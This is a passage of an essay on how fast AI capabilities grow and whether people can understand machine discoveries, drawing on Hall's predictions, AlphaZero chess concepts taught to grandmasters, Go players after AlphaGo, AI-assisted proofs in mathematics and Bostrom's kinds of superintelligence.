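Testing predictions on later data helps only a little in detecting a ceiling. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fits several curves to past scores and checks how well each one predicts scores not used to fit it. Three of its four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to models that reason step by step. Lenski's group used a similar check on its bacteria. Both checks can show which curve predicts better within the range of the data, but neither can detect a ceiling beyond that range.

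Slowing growth would not prove a ceiling exists, either. A benchmark score must level off as it nears 100 percent, even if the model keeps improving, and scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are already close to that point. Progress could also slow because a company runs short of chips or money.

A time horizon also measures the length of tasks, whereas the universality hypothesis is about what kinds of things a learner can learn. Horizons on software tasks could grow forever while models remained unable to choose a good research question. Tracking the tasks that models fail every time would be more informative. If successive generations of models kept failing the same kind of task, whatever their training and tools, that would suggest a fixed ceiling, even if the average horizon kept doubling.

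### Programmers before truck drivers

In 2007, Hall predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. In a footnote, he gives a computer scientist's explanation that a machine needs general knowledge of the world to understand what somebody wants a program to do.

The forecast was wrong, though the explanation was reasonable. Language models acquired much of that general knowledge from text, which also contained a lot of code. Programming also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can run the code a model writes and check the result. Models became strong programmers while driverless vehicles were still limited to certain places.

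Hall also predicted that a takeoff, in which self-improvement feeds on itself, would be slower than many people feared. He thought unlimited feedback would require a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists. He expected that engineers would first need a theory of mind, and then years to turn it into software. Developers instead got capable models without such a theory, by training large networks on huge amounts of data.

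The rest of the prediction is harder to assess. Research at Anthropic sped up before its models could do the most important work alone, so the feedback began without a community of machine scientists. But a community of human scientists still chose the problems and judged the results, while the models did much of the labour. Doubling the pace of research is also far from unlimited feedback, and models still lag in the kind of judgement that Hall associated with scientists.

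Hall wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would "simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. A single IQ score doesn't describe the models of 2026 well, because they can solve problems that the best mathematicians couldn't and still fail to design a useful test for METR. If Hall is right about what a takeoff needs, the pace of improvement should rise sharply once models can choose research directions as well as people can, though an equally fast rise before then would mean his requirement was too strict.

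## Whether people can understand what machines discover

Hall reasons that if human intelligence is universal, then people can learn and understand anything that another universal learner can, given enough time. Machines may have more speed and memory, but they will "differ quantitatively and not qualitatively". Hall found this conclusion the most heartening, and it can now be tested because some AI models can solve problems that the best mathematicians couldn't.

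A person might check a machine's discovery, understand it, or be able to find it without help. Checking means confirming that the result is true, which a person can do by following a proof one step at a time with pencil and paper, without grasping the idea behind it. Understanding also requires being able to explain why the result is true and use the idea on new problems. Hall's conclusion is about understanding. If human brains work by computable processes, Putnam's argument implies that people could not find everything for themselves.

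### Grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev, Hassabis and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that human players don't use and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for weighted sums of these numbers that were higher throughout the line of play AlphaZero chose than in the lines it rejected, and treated each such sum as a candidate concept. For each candidate, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero whose play did not show the concept, trained it on example positions, and tested whether it chose better moves in new ones. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.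 They dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because these did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. Fewer than 20 in every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They first tried about four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried about four more per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

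| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a black pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences, so White could later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before being taught it and two afterwards.

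Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so scores may have risen because the second set of puzzles was easier. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, though Schut and colleagues think such experienced players do that anyway. The failures are also hard to interpret, because the grandmasters had limited time. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

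### Go players since AlphaGo

Go provides a much larger sample. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Professionals played better after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and these new moves became better on average.

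*Computers and chess masters* describes evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Korean players who had no access to such a program while serving in the army did not improve significantly, while their peers did. The paper also describes a study in which move quality rose by about two percentage points and then levelled off in less than two years.

People still play Go far worse than the best programs. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would beat it in about one game in 1,600. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie, then the world's top player, who said after losing to a program in 2017 that "not a single human has touched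 the edge of the truth of Go". That program did not play perfectly either, since AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 a few months later.

Much of this gap comes from speed. When David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind had AlphaGo Zero's network choose moves without searching ahead, its rating fell to 3,055, well below the best humans. Some of its moves may have no explanation shorter than the search itself, in which case there is nothing beyond the search for people to understand.

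### A strategy that one person in 600 found

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates finding a strategy from learning it. The 1,155 participants played a game of ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and 400 points each. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points, from ten links worth 200 each. A player who first accepted three losses of 50 could then take seven links worth 400, for a total of 2,650.

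A machine-learning program found the second strategy in about five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks. One of the 600 participants in the all-human groups discovered it. Other groups had three machine players in the first of five generations, and each later player could watch someone from the generation before. In all 15 of these groups, someone in the second generation learned the strategy, and nine groups kept it through the fifth. Players never saw the same network twice, so they could not succeed by memorising moves. In each later generation, about 30 to 50 percent of players described the strategy in writing.

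The players had only minutes to explore, so the experiment does not show that people could never have found the strategy. Brinkmann and colleagues also chose the game after trying others. In some, people found the best strategy without help. In others, the best strategy required such a long and exact sequence of moves that people could not learn it and pass it on. The experiment therefore shows that some strategies are hard for people to find but easy to learn, without showing how common such strategies are.

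### A counterexample anyone can check

A mathematical discovery from July 2026 fits the same description. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, the map never sends two sufficiently close points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart, so another polynomial map can always reverse it.

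On 20 July, Levent Alpöge, who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced a map in three variables that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026). Computer-checked versions appeared the same day.

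Part of the check takes only school arithmetic. The map's third output is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*. At the point (0, 0, −1/4), every term is zero. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the output is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5, which is also zero. The other two outputs also match, so the map sends both points to the same place. A longer but routine calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere.

None of this explains why such a map exists. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calculates that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel, while a general polynomial of this kind has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A blind search would therefore have been very unlikely to find the map.

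Tao's post, dated the next day, gives a geometric explanation that starts with multiplying polynomials. The cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which bracket is the linear factor. A map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one therefore sends three pairs to the same cubic. But a small change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so someone who knows roughly which pair it came from can tell which root belongs to the linear factor. The map is therefore reversible near any one pair but not overall, as a counterexample requires.

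The remaining step is to restrict the map to a set of pairs that has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one kind of restriction works, but has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, accounts for which terms appear in the original formulas but not for the numbers in front of them. So mathematicians understood most of the discovery within a day, though nobody had found it in 87 years. Tao had some help from a chatbot, which he used to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations.

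### A proof that arrived unreadable

The Exponential Time Hypothesis took more work to understand. It concerns a puzzle about switches that can each be on or off. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The puzzle is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the rules. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so trying them all soon takes too long. Better methods had reduced the growth per switch from a factor of 2 to about 1.3. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every method would have some fixed growth factor above 1 that it could not beat. In October 2026 OpenAI's model proved them wrong with a method whose running time eventually grows more slowly than it would with any fixed factor above 1.

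OpenAI had confirmed the proof with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. In *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a China Science Daily report, 许 (2026) wrote that the company asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand and present the result. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, and the team rewrote it before OpenAI released it. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. OpenAI's team still planned to produce a fully readable proof and hold review meetings into 2027.

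For a short time, people knew this result mainly because a computer had checked it. Even when a computer has checked a proof, somebody must read the formal statement to make sure it expresses the intended claim, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* Szeider read the statement in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it does express the claim, although for a weaker bound than the paper's.

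People have to understand the proof to understand the discovery, because they won't learn much by running the algorithm. Szeider calculated that it tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> switches or rules. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

### More proofs than readers

People may be able to understand each discovery but still fall behind as more are released. On 6 October, OpenAI released results in 722 manuscripts. If they averaged 30 pages, someone reading five pages a day would need almost 12 years to finish them, while 722 specialists reading one each at that pace would need six days. But if a company released as many every week, those specialists would have little time for anything else, and unread manuscripts would accumulate whenever one of them got stuck.

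Machines can ease this rate limit. According to the Xena Project, about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. A model can also explain a paper, as Astra did when Moshkovitz could not read the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture without help. But readers who rely on a model's explanation have to test it, because a clear explanation can still be wrong.

Some proofs are too long for anyone to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied triples of whole numbers that satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. They showed that it is possible to colour every number from 1 to 7,824 red or blue without making any such triple a single colour, but not every number from 1 to 7,825. The computer's proof filled about 200 terabytes, roughly 100,000 times what one person could take in over a lifetime at ten bits per second.

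Mathematicians understand how the computer searched and why the search settles the question. Nobody knows a short explanation for why the limit is 7,825, but no machine is known to have found one either. A proof like this would count against Hall's view only if some other learner understood it in a way that people could not learn.

### Which discoveries people get to understand

The machine discoveries that people have understood are a biased sample. Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters only concepts that had passed a test of teachability. Many of the candidates the researchers removed were probably familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so they were not necessarily too hard for people. But a concept that no student could learn would never have reached the grandmasters. Mathematicians likewise write more about results they can explain. The models used in mathematics also learned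 it from human writing and worked on human problems, so their proofs mostly use concepts people already have.

Brinkmann and colleagues mention AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as a contrasting case. Biologists use its predictions, but people have not turned what it learned into new intuitions of their own. That could mean that AlphaFold has found rules people can't grasp, that nobody has extracted the rules yet, or that there are no simple rules to extract.

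For a fairer test, researchers could choose 100 machine discoveries at random, before anyone had tried to explain them, and record which ones experts could explain and use after one, five and twenty years. They could also have the machine that made each discovery teach it to another machine, as in the chess study. If the second machine could learn an idea from a few examples and apply it to new problems, there would be more to learn than a long calculation. If people kept failing to learn such an idea despite good teaching, that would be evidence of a ceiling.

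### Faster, or different in kind

In online debates about AI, some people defend a view close to Hall's. They argue that human civilisation can build rockets, which chimpanzees could never do, but that nobody has named a useful thing a superintelligence could do that human civilisation could not do before the universe ends. A superintelligence might have a huge working memory, follow thousands of lines of thought at once and solve in a week what would take people centuries. On this view, it would only do faster what people could have done themselves.

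One reply is that failing to think of an example is weak evidence, since a chimpanzee could not have offered rockets as one. Defenders answer that people, unlike chimpanzees, have languages in which they could at least describe such a problem. But they admit that being able to describe a problem doesn't mean being able to solve it.

Another reply is that humans may be close to the least intelligent species that could build a civilisation, because our ancestors built civilisations soon, by evolutionary standards, after they became able to. It would be a strange coincidence if humans were also close to the highest possible intelligence. This is a good reason to expect minds far more capable than ours, but it doesn't settle whether people could learn what those minds know, because the first species able to learn without a fixed ceiling would also be among the least capable of the species that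 can.

Critics also argue that large differences in quantity can have the same effect as a difference in kind. If a plan has 100 steps and a person gets each one right 95 percent of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 0.6 percent of the time. A machine that made one mistake in 100 million steps would almost always succeed. People could reduce their errors by checking every step, but that takes time, and a rival may act first. How dangerous a superintelligence might be depends more on such differences than on whether people could eventually understand its plans.

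The philosopher Nick Bostrom separates these possibilities in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that humans are smarter than other animals. Bostrom thinks a quality superintelligence could solve some problems that one that was only fast could not solve in practice. But he also argues that each kind could eventually build the other, so they have the same "indirect reach", meaning what they could achieve with the help of anything they might build. If people can build a superintelligence, their indirect reach is the same too.

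This is why the defenders in the online debates usually exclude whatever people could do by building advanced AI. Otherwise anything a superintelligence did would count as something human civilisation could do. Hall's conclusion needs a similar restriction, because building a mind that understands something is different from understanding it. People might build a quality superintelligence, ask it for a theory of consciousness, and confirm all the theory's predictions. Hall would be right only if people could also learn the theory well enough to explain and extend it themselves.
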